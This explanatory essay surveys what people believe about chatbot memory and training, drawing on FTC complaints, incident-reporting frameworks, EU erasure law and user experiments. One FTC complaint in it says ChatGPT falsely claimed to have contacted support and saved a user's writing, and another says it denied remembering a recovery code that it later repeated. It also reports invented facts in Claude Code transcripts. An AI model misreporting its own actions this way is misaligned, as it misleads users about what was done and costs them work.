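In one exchange about Claude Code, a user supplied feedback codes that let bcherny find and read five transcripts. Anthropic's records showed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default effort had not caused the problem. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, it had not done any thinking first. Where it had thought at length, its answers were correct. bcherny suspected the feature that lets the model decide how much to think, and suggested a way to turn it off. Five transcripts are not enough to prove his explanation.

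A model's name may not show whether the model has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. A user who recorded only the name would have thought that both tests involved the same model. Where a product offers a dated version, it is better to record that.

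Repeated trials also need a baseline for how often the same version gives different answers. Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version's answers differed 2.8 per cent of the time, and the June version's 7.0 per cent. Between March and June, 27 per cent of answers changed, far more than this inconsistency could explain.

Most users have no baseline for comparison, because by the time they notice a decline, the earlier version is gone. The best substitute is to save a few prompts, with several replies to each, while the chatbot is working well, and run them again when it seems worse. Ordinary prompts with no personal details are best, since sending a conversation to the company as feedback gives its staff permission to read it.

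## Complaints, incident records and rules

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, stores complaints from the public in a database called Consumer Sentinel. In 2025 two news outlets used public records requests to obtain complaints about chatbots. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* counts 93 complaints about ChatGPT over roughly a year. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some complaints may be in both sets, so the totals can't be added.

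The FTC had removed names, and neither outlet could check the claims. Many of the complaints have nothing to do with how chatbots work, such as those from people who couldn't cancel subscriptions or had lost money to criminals selling a fake xAI cryptocurrency. Some complaints are also not independent. In FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), the complaint file, at least four people used the same template to object to OpenAI's withdrawal of older models, and one had left the placeholder "(Country)" in the text. The totals are therefore poor evidence of how often chatbots cause harm. The individual complaints are more useful, because many people describe both what happened and what they think caused it.

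### What people told the FTC

One person typed an account recovery code into ChatGPT, which replied that it could not remember such things. In a new chat, the person asked for the code and got it back exactly. ChatGPT is very unlikely to have guessed the exact code, and its memory feature can carry text from one chat to another. The two replies contradict each other, so the complaint doesn't depend on any theory of how ChatGPT works.

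Another user cleared ChatGPT's memory and checked that the list was empty, but their name and school later came up again. When asked why, ChatGPT attributed this to "system context" or a temporary cache. The user did not trust this answer and suspected a connection with a court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats that summer. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew the details from the user's old chats, if those were still in the account. The 2026 audit of five chatbots makes it more believable that the details came back, whatever the cause.

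The court order is also relevant to a complaint from a subscriber who had deleted an account by accident. OpenAI's support staff said the data was gone, and the subscriber replied that the company was legally required to keep it. The subscriber was probably right that copies existed, but support staff may not be able to restore a copy held for a lawsuit.

Complaints about learning often rely on the chatbot's own statements. The same subscriber reported that ChatGPT had "admitted" to ignoring a training opt-out. A European user wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had confirmed that OpenAI took the user's ideas for a June 2025 update. In Gizmodo's set, a person in North Carolina believed that OpenAI had updated its model with their work, and cited the system's admissions. Like other statements a chatbot makes about its own training, these admissions are almost worthless as evidence. To find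 out whether it had respected the opt-out, OpenAI would have to check the account's settings and its own training data.

Other complainants had better evidence. One had compared DeepSeek's assurance that it kept no logs with the company's privacy policy, which said that it collected chat history. Anyone can repeat that comparison. A Grok user opted out after discovering that training on conversations was on by default, but worried that earlier chats might already have been used to train a model. The user correctly understood that opting out can stop future training on chats but can't undo past training.

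Some people inferred intent from a chatbot's statements. A user in Pennsylvania told the FTC that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have contacted human support and saved the user's writing. It had done neither, and the user lost hours of work. ChatGPT later gave the explanation that it was programmed to put the brand before customers. The complaint describes a serious failure, but its evidence of motive is weak, and an official who focused on motive might dismiss the whole complaint.

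An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency does not answer every complaint, but uses complaints to decide where to investigate and to inform consumers about trends. Mistaken explanations in complaints could therefore influence the FTC's choices, but nothing in these records shows that they have. The spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any AI company.

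### The fields in an incident report

Incident databases are meant to be more orderly than collections of complaints. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, relies on published sources. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. Editors must also apply a "but-for" test by judging whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Ordinary complaints that a product has become worse don't qualify unless they involve a meaningful consequence.

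*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents, seven of them mandatory. It was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose incident monitor was then collecting cases from news media, with plans to accept reports from anyone.

Legal reporting duties mostly fall on companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists what the reports should contain. California's frontier AI law, also from 2025, covers "critical safety incidents", a category for catastrophic dangers such as loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. Members of the public can also report these incidents.

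| Information | AI Incident Database | OECD framework | EU code of practice | California law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Yes, with rules for uncertain dates | Optional | Start and end dates | Required |
| Product or model | Named product or model | Name and version, optional | Model involved | No separate field |
| State of product memory | No field | No field | No separate field | No separate field |
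| How to reproduce the event | No field | Optional | Inputs that contributed to the output | No separate field |
| The AI's part in the harm | Editors apply the but-for test | Required | Chain of events and root-cause analysis | Reasons the event qualifies |

The OECD's mandatory fields are awkward for chatbot users. They must state how the AI system is related to the incident, which they may have no way of knowing, but they can leave out the date and the product version, which they could often supply. There is an optional box for incidents linked to training data, but none for product memory. Someone who mistakenly believes that a chatbot learned their secret through training may tick that box, and the incident could then be wrongly counted as a training data problem.

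This possible error is inferred from the form's design, whereas the ambiguous use of "data leak" in the monitor's entry on Samsung is documented. A person could also explain the doubt in the form's free-text fields. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

### "The chatbot told a stranger my secret"

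Suppose a woman tells a chatbot on Monday that she is leaving her law firm to open a bakery. On Thursday she sees a stranger's screenshot of a reply from the same chatbot about a lawyer who leaves her firm to open a bakery. She reports that the chatbot told a stranger her secret. Two complaints in FedScoop's file raise a similar problem. One person wrote that ChatGPT had given the full names of their infant grandsons without being told them. Another believed that Grok had somehow read documents from the computer's clipboard.

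An investigator would have to consider at least five explanations for the bakery reply.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Server records showing her data in the stranger's session | The company |
| Product memory or a shared space | A shared account or project, or a message sent from her connected email | The users and the company |
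| Training | Her chat in the training data, and the same distinctive text in replies to unconnected accounts | The company, though outsiders can repeat the prompt |
| Web search | A public page that mentions her plan | Anyone who finds the page |
| Coincidence | Similar stories from the same prompt in unconnected accounts | Anyone with access to the same version |

The dates and the model version could rule out training. If both people used the same fixed weights, her Monday message could not have entered them by Thursday, though the other four explanations would still be possible. The exact wording matters too, because a common story like a lawyer opening a bakery could match by coincidence, but a recovery code or the name of an unregistered business probably wouldn't.

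None of the four sets of fields would let an investigator identify the cause from the woman's report alone. She doesn't know what was in the stranger's context, and the stranger probably doesn't either. If she supplied the dates, version and full text, an outsider could eliminate some explanations, but would usually need the company's records to distinguish a software fault from product memory.

The cause also affects which rules apply. California's law would not cover the case. In the EU, the GDPR generally requires a company to notify the authorities of a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A server fault that showed her chat to the stranger would count as a breach, but a coincidence would not. Text that a model had memorised would be harder to classify, because the law defines a breach as a failure of security.

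The AI Incident Database has a similar difficulty. Atherton and McGregor exclude data exposures caused by ordinary access controls rather than by an AI component. The 2023 fault that showed ChatGPT users other people's chat titles would probably not count as an AI incident under that rule, but the same disclosure through memorisation probably would. The woman would need to know the cause to tell whether her case belonged in the database. Editors are told to preserve unclear reports and ask for a review rather than guess, which is sensible, but the reviewers wouldn't have the server records either.

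Better forms would not remove all of this uncertainty. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty in AI incident reporting is unavoidable.

### Finding real faults with imperfect theories

People can notice a problem with a product even if they misunderstand how it works. In 2021 a team led by Hong Shen, then at Carnegie Mellon University, described "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users come across harmful behaviour in a product, tell others, and work together to propose and test explanations. Sometimes the company then changes the product.

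In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo crop seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones, and they posted their own tests. Some also suspected that it focused on women's bodies. Twitter's researchers reported the following year that the crop did favour white people, by 4 per cent relative to equal treatment, but they found no evidence that it focused on women's bodies. When the crop missed a person's head, it usually landed on something like the number on a sports shirt.

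Alicia DeVos and colleagues later found that people's own experiences of bias strongly shaped where they looked for it. This helps users find harms a development team might miss, but it can also lead them to overlook harms outside their experience.

A belief that chatbots learn from their users probably works in a similar way. It gives people a reason to look for their own words in a chatbot's replies, so they may notice when a supposedly forgotten code comes back. It can also lead them to mistake a coincidence for copying. One complainant in FedScoop's file had opted out of training but saw new ChatGPT features that resembled their creative work, and concluded that OpenAI had copied it. The complainant couldn't test this theory the way Twitter users could test theirs, by uploading another pair of photographs, because the evidence was inside OpenAI.

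### Whether the reporter needs to know the cause

There is a good case that none of this should worry regulators much. They need to hear that somebody was harmed, and the company, which has the logs, should find out why. Nobody expects a patient who reports a rash after taking a new medicine to explain the chemistry. Requiring a correct technical explanation on a form would mostly discourage people from reporting.

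Other industries also look for the causes of incidents after people report them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how incident reports in fields such as aviation and healthcare provide data that later helps people find root causes and trends. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and likewise considers how to learn from incidents once people have reported them, including through voluntary channels. The EU's code of practice divides the work in the same way, asking the company for the root-cause analysis.

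Responsibility for a chatbot's error can sometimes be settled without diagnosing the technical cause. Lin cites the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The customer did not have to show whether the error came from the weights, the system prompt or an outdated document.

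This argument is persuasive about who should carry the burden, but it depends on two conditions. First, the people who receive reports must keep the observation separate from the explanation. They should keep "A recovery code appeared in a new chat" on record even if the next sentence, about what ChatGPT has learned, is wrong. Second, someone outside the company must be able to check its answer, because companies have an interest in the result and their early explanations can be incomplete, as Anthropic's were during the Claude Code dispute in 2026.

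No study appears to have measured how often folk theories make incident reports wrong. In the FTC files, some people offer a chatbot's "admission" as evidence, but the files don't establish how many complaints this makes inaccurate or whether it misled any official. Mistaken theories plausibly lead some people to report the wrong cause, and others to report nothing because they assume a leak is just how AI learns. To measure this, researchers would need to compare reporters' explanations with causes that investigators had established independently, and they would have a harder time finding the people who never reported.

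### Confusion in publishers' policies

Institutions can also confuse the different kinds of memory. Lin examined AI policies from the publisher SAGE and two psychology associations, the APS and the APA, as they stood on 1 April 2026. The policies govern authors and reviewers, who may handle unpublished research.

The APA warns that the organisation running a generative AI system "will likely have access to" whatever people enter. Lin objects that this wording implies all generative AI systems handle data the same way. Products differ in what they log, how long they keep it and whether they reuse it for training. Lin would prefer the policy to specify where the information is stored, who can access it and what rules apply.

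The criticism is fair, but the APA's sentence is vague rather than false. It is a reasonable warning about an ordinary ChatGPT account. It is still literally true when a university runs a model on its own computers, because the university is then the organisation with access. The sentence becomes a problem when a journal uses it to justify the same ban for both systems. A reviewer who puts a manuscript into a consumer chatbot sends it to an outside company, while one who uses the university's system may not send it anywhere.

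Lin finds related confusions in other passages. SAGE and the APS warn that a model may know nothing about events after its training cutoff, without allowing for products that search the web. Both also warn that models may reproduce long passages from existing sources. This is a real risk, but Lin thinks the emphasis on copying distracts from uncredited paraphrase and borrowed arguments, which are more common.

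These passages were selected, so they show that some official rules contain such confusion but not how common it is. Its effects are also unclear. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70 per cent of journals had AI policies, yet AI-assisted writing grew at similar rates in journals with and without them. If authors largely ignore the policies, a badly worded sentence may have little effect. Courts have had a related problem. After lawyers filed invented citations in *Mata v. Avianca*, some judges issued orders about "AI use" in general instead of about fabricated sources.

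### Deleting a chat and changing a model

The confusion between logs and weights matters most when somebody asks a company to erase their data. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a company relied on. Malki and colleagues explain that erasure should in practice cover backups as well as live copies. A company can do this for a chat log by finding the record and deleting it.

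A trained model has no such record. During training, each batch of text slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later batches change the same weights again. Subtracting one chat's contribution would not restore the model, because every later change was calculated from weights that the chat had already altered. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the chat, which is far too expensive to do for each request. According to Malki and colleagues, unlearning methods perform questionably on large language models. Some also depend on private data coming in separable items, which is rarely true of conversation.

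European authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data, which partly determines whether the law requires unlearning. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold fragments of words and mathematical relations between them, not information about an identifiable person. On this view, people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but can't demand that anything be erased from the model itself.

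The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different position in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of ordinary queries producing such data are both insignificant. Under this test, a model may contain personal data, which Hamburg had ruled out, and memorisation is a legal question as well as a technical one.

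Even if a model contains personal data, a person may not be able to have it removed. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing such a request. The Board said that authorities could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if the measure was proportionate.

In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. Deleting a whole model avoids the problem of having to remove one person's data from it. Authorities are unlikely to order this over a single chat.

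## Experiments on beliefs and trust

Interviews and complaints can record what people believed and did, but not whether the belief caused the behaviour. Experimenters can test this by giving randomly assigned groups different ideas about the same chatbot and comparing the results. Many of these studies measure trust, which can mean at least three things. People may trust a chatbot to give correct answers, trust it with private information, or trust the company that runs it.

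The same belief can have different effects on trust in a chatbot's advice, willingness to confide in it, and trust in the company that runs it. A woman who thinks ChatGPT remembers everything she types may expect better advice about her marriage but also decide not to mention her depression. Her opinion of OpenAI may depend on whether she knew it was keeping notes. Researchers often divide trust in other ways. For example, *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) separates cognitive trust, based on competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on emotional bonds and goodwill. Someone could have both kinds of trust in a chatbot and still doubt that the company deletes chats when it says it does.

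### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed short videos to American adults with no special knowledge of AI. The three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from data, but differed in one part. The machine video explained how a model produces text, the tool video described tasks it is good for, and the companion video presented it as a possible social partner with intentions. A fourth group watched nothing. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought language models had each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

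The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For cognitive capacities, which included remembering, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. For a group of mostly emotional capacities, which also included having intentions, they were 2.15 and 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities hardly differed. Because the researchers assigned the videos at random, this is good evidence that the companion video caused the differences, though the largest were only about half a point. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings.

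The tool group trusted language models' output most, at 4.77 out of 7, and the companion group trusted it least, at 4.31. The tool video also covered what models do well, so this difference does not prove that believing in a mind lowers trust in accuracy.

Nine months later the researchers showed the videos to 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from an invented system called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves.

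The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos had no detectable effect on how often people gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.8 per cent after no video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video and 74.4 per cent after the tool video.

The machine video did have a narrower effect, making people more sensitive to contradictions in Theta's replies. Across all groups, agreement with Theta fell from 85.2 per cent when its reply was consistent to 62.3 per cent when it contradicted itself. In the machine group it fell further, from 87.3 to 57.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay vigilant. Vigilance would not necessarily lead people to more correct answers, because half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer.

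The companion video's effect also weakened with use. Viewers rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.41 if they answered the questions first, and at 5.83 if they did the ratings first.

### The same chatbot, introduced differently

In an earlier experiment, published in 2023 and described in MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people spent about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. Beforehand, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about them, another that it was manipulative and a third that it had no motives. Half of each group used a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

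Most participants believed what they were told about the chatbot when it was described as caring (88 per cent) or neutral (79 per cent), but only 44 per cent did when it was described as manipulative. Those told it was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly, although all the groups used the same software. These differences were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA.

The paper behind the article, *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, reports that people who perceived a caring motive also found the chatbot more trustworthy. This is weaker evidence that the belief caused the trust, because it compares people by what they came to believe rather than by what the researchers told them. People who already liked chatbots may have been more willing both to accept the flattering description and to trust the chatbot.

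Participants who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly, and its replies became warmer too. Suspicion had the opposite effect. This didn't require any change to GPT-3's weights, because the user's messages were part of the context. But a user could easily take the friendlier replies as proof that the chatbot cared or had learned to like them.

In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, cited in *Before Bringing It Up*, trained people wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot. Sharing their feelings had similar effects on participants whether they believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. However, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing aid after researchers described the values it might have.

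### Belief in a mind and taking advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer attributed to ChatGPT, and let them change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 per cent of the time. People switched 58 per cent of the time when it contradicted them, and overall their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones. The study did not try to change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT.

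Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. Those who rated it higher for intelligence, which covered traits such as knowing, reasoning and memory, took its advice more often. An intelligence rating 10 points higher was associated with at least three percentage points more switching. Those who thought it more capable of feelings such as happiness and fear took its advice somewhat less often.

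People who thought ChatGPT more conscious tended to take its advice slightly less (correlation −0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive correlation. Yet they also said they trusted its advice more in general (correlation 0.25). A survey of stated trust could therefore suggest that belief in consciousness makes people follow chatbots' advice, which their behaviour in this task doesn't support.

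All of these results are correlations. People may follow ChatGPT because they think it is intelligent, or they may think it is intelligent because it has served them well.

The results also show little about people's beliefs about product memory or training. A model answers questions about populations using facts retained in its weights, so a participant who gave ChatGPT a high score for memory may have meant only that it knows many facts. The score doesn't show whether they expected ChatGPT to bring up their divorce in a conversation a month later. "Remembering things" in Chen and colleagues' survey is just as ambiguous, and people who agreed with it were partly right because ChatGPT already had a memory feature. The survey's three videos also explained learning from data in the same way, so comparing the video groups can't show how that explanation affected trust.

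### Looking for faults

People can also come to trust a chatbot more after looking for its faults. For *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to look for problematic, questionable or unfair replies. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong.

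*Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, a University of Maryland paper, reports that many participants treated the session as a personal audit. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of sources as signs of reliability.

Tolsdorf and colleagues think the increase is probably due partly to a mistaken belief that each chatbot reply is deliberate and reasoned rather than drawn from probabilities. Someone who believes this may take one fair answer as the chatbot's settled position. But if a fault appears in one reply in twenty, a person who asks the question twice has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

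The researchers measured trust before and after the probing, so ordinary use of a helpful chatbot might have raised it just as much. Participants who initially trusted the chatbot most were also less likely to flag problems. This is another correlation. Trust may have made them less careful, or they may have had a different idea of what counts as a problem.

### Experiments that vary memory

Researchers at Google DeepMind, part of a company that offers memory in its own chatbot, tested the effects of memory directly in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first started afresh every day. The second had a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions in its system prompt, similar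 to the memory feature in chatbot products. The third had a profile based on a questionnaire the person had filled in beforehand.

The table compares the version with memory to the one that started afresh. Each effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical variation in scores. Researchers usually call an effect size of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Effect size | Result |
|---|---|---|
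| Feeling that the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies | 0.67 | Clear increase |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.03 | No detectable difference |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | 0.05 | No detectable difference |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | 0.17 | Small increase, exploratory |
| Disclosure, by people's own account | 0.00 | No detectable difference |
| Disclosures counted in their messages | 0.25 | Just short of significance, exploratory |
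| Regret about what they had shared or decided | 0.08 | No detectable difference |

People noticed the chatbot's memory, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more bad suggestions. They may have told it slightly more than they realised, since disclosures in their messages increased faster over the five days than in the group without memory. The researchers didn't correct that analysis for the number of tests they ran, so another study would need to confirm the result.

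Some changes came from repeated use rather than memory. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI.

One result shows how easily researchers could credit memory with an effect it didn't have. On the first day, people using the version with memory were less willing to take its advice than the comparison group, although it had nothing to remember yet. The better of the explanations Akbulut and colleagues mention is that the system prompt already contained instructions for personalising replies. They also suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the difference appeared before the chatbot had any information about them.

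Kirk and colleagues had earlier run a similar trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which only some chatbots had access to previous chats. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, this access did not affect people's social and emotional health or how appealing they found the chatbot, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to think that AI is conscious. This is the clearest evidence that giving a chatbot memory makes people more likely to believe it has a mind.

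In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) instead varied what a chatbot told people about its memory. One version introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would not remember the conversation, and the other as a companion that would. The companion version also displayed the first chat when people returned the next day. The 127 participants, all in the United States, had one conversation about loneliness and another about their tastes and hobbies, in random order.

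People felt more comfortable talking about loneliness with the stranger (5.98 out of 7) than with the companion (5.54). The difference appeared only when the conversation about loneliness came first. When the chat about hobbies came first, people were more eager to keep using the companion. The promise to forget had no detectable effect on how honest people said they were or how much they wrote.

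The versions differed in more than the promise, so the stranger's manner may have contributed to people's comfort. The promise was true of later chats but not of the logs, because the researchers stored everything that participants typed to either version, although they did not read it. Participants may have felt more comfortable partly because they assumed that a chatbot that forgets leaves no record.

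People may also object to how a system uses what it remembers. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which personalisation that ignored people's privacy preferences made them more concerned about privacy, less trusting of the system and less willing to use it. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbot used what people had said in earlier advice sessions to give more advice of the same kind, which may help explain why people did not react to it in a comparable way.

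A belief about training can encourage disclosure too. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) interviewed users of AI companions, some of whom thought that sharing vulnerable details would improve their own conversations and help the company make better companions. Nobody appears to have tested this belief in an experiment.

### Knowing how the system works

Teaching people how language models are trained does not clearly change how much they trust the models. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), one group played the part of a language model going through training. They later reported higher AI literacy than a comparison group (average scores of 55.2 and 51.4). But trust fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among the role-players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among the others. Both groups had also learned about AI's limitations, which may explain the fall better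 than the lesson on training does.

Knowledge and reliance can also go together. Among the 407 participants in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who rated their own AI literacy more highly trusted the chatbot's competence less but relied on it more. This is a correlation based on self-ratings. Experienced users may know that a chatbot makes mistakes but still accept its answers because checking takes longer.

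Lessons on using chatbots have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that one lesson improved how students used a chatbot in a science task. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) trained 60 people to write better prompts. The chatbot then repeated fewer of their mistakes, but errors still spread.

None of these experiments appears to report trust in the company as a separate result. That trust matters for deletion and training opt-outs because users have to rely on the company to honor their requests. Someone who learns that chatting doesn't change the model's weights might worry less about strangers seeing their secrets and more about staff who can read the chat logs. To detect both changes, researchers would have to explain the logs to some users but not others, then ask everyone whether they would tell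 the chatbot about a diagnosis and whether they believed the company's promise to delete it.

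## Tests of disclosure designs

It matters whether a test of a notice, lesson or display measured understanding, behaviour, trust or only liking, because a design can succeed on one measure and fail on another. People may like a design without learning anything from it, or learn something but keep typing the same things into the chatbot. More trust isn't necessarily a good result, because someone who discovers a real weakness in a product should trust it less.

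### A radio station, a grade and a news feed

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether a short lesson could teach people how a music recommender works. They built an internet radio service called AuPair, which users could steer by rating songs or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. All 62 participants had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how AuPair worked internally, such as how it decided two artists were similar and where it got the words that described them. Everyone then used the service for five days.

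Participants answered six questions about which action would best produce a certain result, such as more music like the Beatles. The group with the longer lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days. Neither group's average score changed significantly between those days, so use alone taught people little. The group with the shorter lesson still became more confident, rating its understanding at 4.5 out of 7 at first and 5.25 at the end. The same may be true of chatbot users. In the Searchlight poll, regular users knew no more than anyone else about how a chatbot composes a reply.

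The longer lesson had no detectable effect on how satisfied people were with the music. Kulesza and colleagues also report that it made people more confident with computers in general. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the lesson and 16 of the 32 who did not. However, they compared the 22 with an even split, not with the other group. Chance alone would produce a difference between the two groups at least this large about 6 per cent of the time, so this result is only suggestive.

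*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) compared three levels of explanation among 103 participants in an online course, where students marked one another's essays and software adjusted the marks for harsh or unreliable markers. One group received a grade and a sentence saying that it came from their peers. A second group also read a short account of the adjustment. The third group got that account plus the original marks and the changes to them. Everyone then rated the marking system, and these ratings gave a trust score from 0 to 6.

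| Explanation | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after about the expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| How the adjustment works | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| How it works, plus the marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the middle explanation, disappointed students trusted the system as much as the others did, partly because trust was lower among students who got the grade they expected. With the fullest explanation, disappointed students again trusted it less than the others. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the bad grade. The figures may also have given students a good reason for doubt, if they showed that the markers disagreed. The trust score can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it averaged ratings of understanding, fairness, accuracy and trust in peers. The groups were also small, so the study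 is better evidence that more explanation can lower trust than that any particular amount is best.

*Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency* (Rader, Cotter and Cho, 2018) tested several ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed in an online experiment. All of them made people more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct, or whether it behaved sensibly and consistently. Similarly, a chatbot notice might teach users that product memory exists and how to turn it off, but not help them work out whether a particular note about them is accurate.

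### A display of what the chatbot assumes

A chatbot can tailor its replies to a person even when it has no stored notes about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Yida Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a display of what a model seems to infer from the current conversation about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The researchers looked for these inferences in the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes from the context while preparing a reply.

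They needed access to those numbers, so they used a version of Llama 2, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They had language models write thousands of conversations with invented users whose characteristics were known, and recorded the activations from each one. They then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate the characteristics from the activations. During a real chat, the dashboard shows the estimates beside the conversation, with a percentage for each.

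Users can also change an estimate. If someone sets the gender to male, the software shifts the model's activations in the corresponding direction and the model writes a new reply, with no change to its weights. When the researchers asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

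Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Sixteen were students or researchers, so the group was not typical of users. After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time. Over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

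Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had formed estimates about them or that these were so accurate. Nearly half found biased replies, often by changing the settings. One man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day plan after he lowered the setting for his socioeconomic status. Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.11 out of 7), though five found them uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had described them correctly, and discovering stereotypes often reduced that trust.

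The study provides evidence about liking, trust and how people used the controls, but it did not test what they understood about the system. Someone who sees "female" and a percentage on the screen could reasonably think the company has stored this in a permanent profile. To find out, Yida Chen and colleagues would need to ask users where they think the estimate comes from and whether it will still exist tomorrow.

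### A warning before sending

Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT had created nearly all the memory entries in the donated files they studied without being asked. They also designed Attribution Shield, a tool that warns people before this happens. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and whether the entry would be sensitive, then suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

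The predictions come from openly available language models that the researchers supplied with real messages and the entries ChatGPT had made from them. Two of the researchers checked a sample and, depending on the method, rated 78 to 84 per cent of the predictions as very similar to the real entries.

The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94 per cent of the suggestions from one version of the tool, and all of those from another, were less personal than the originals. GPT-4o had also written the rewordings that the tool learned from, so it was not an independent judge, but two of the researchers reached similar figures. They also found that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for about nine in ten of the reworded questions.

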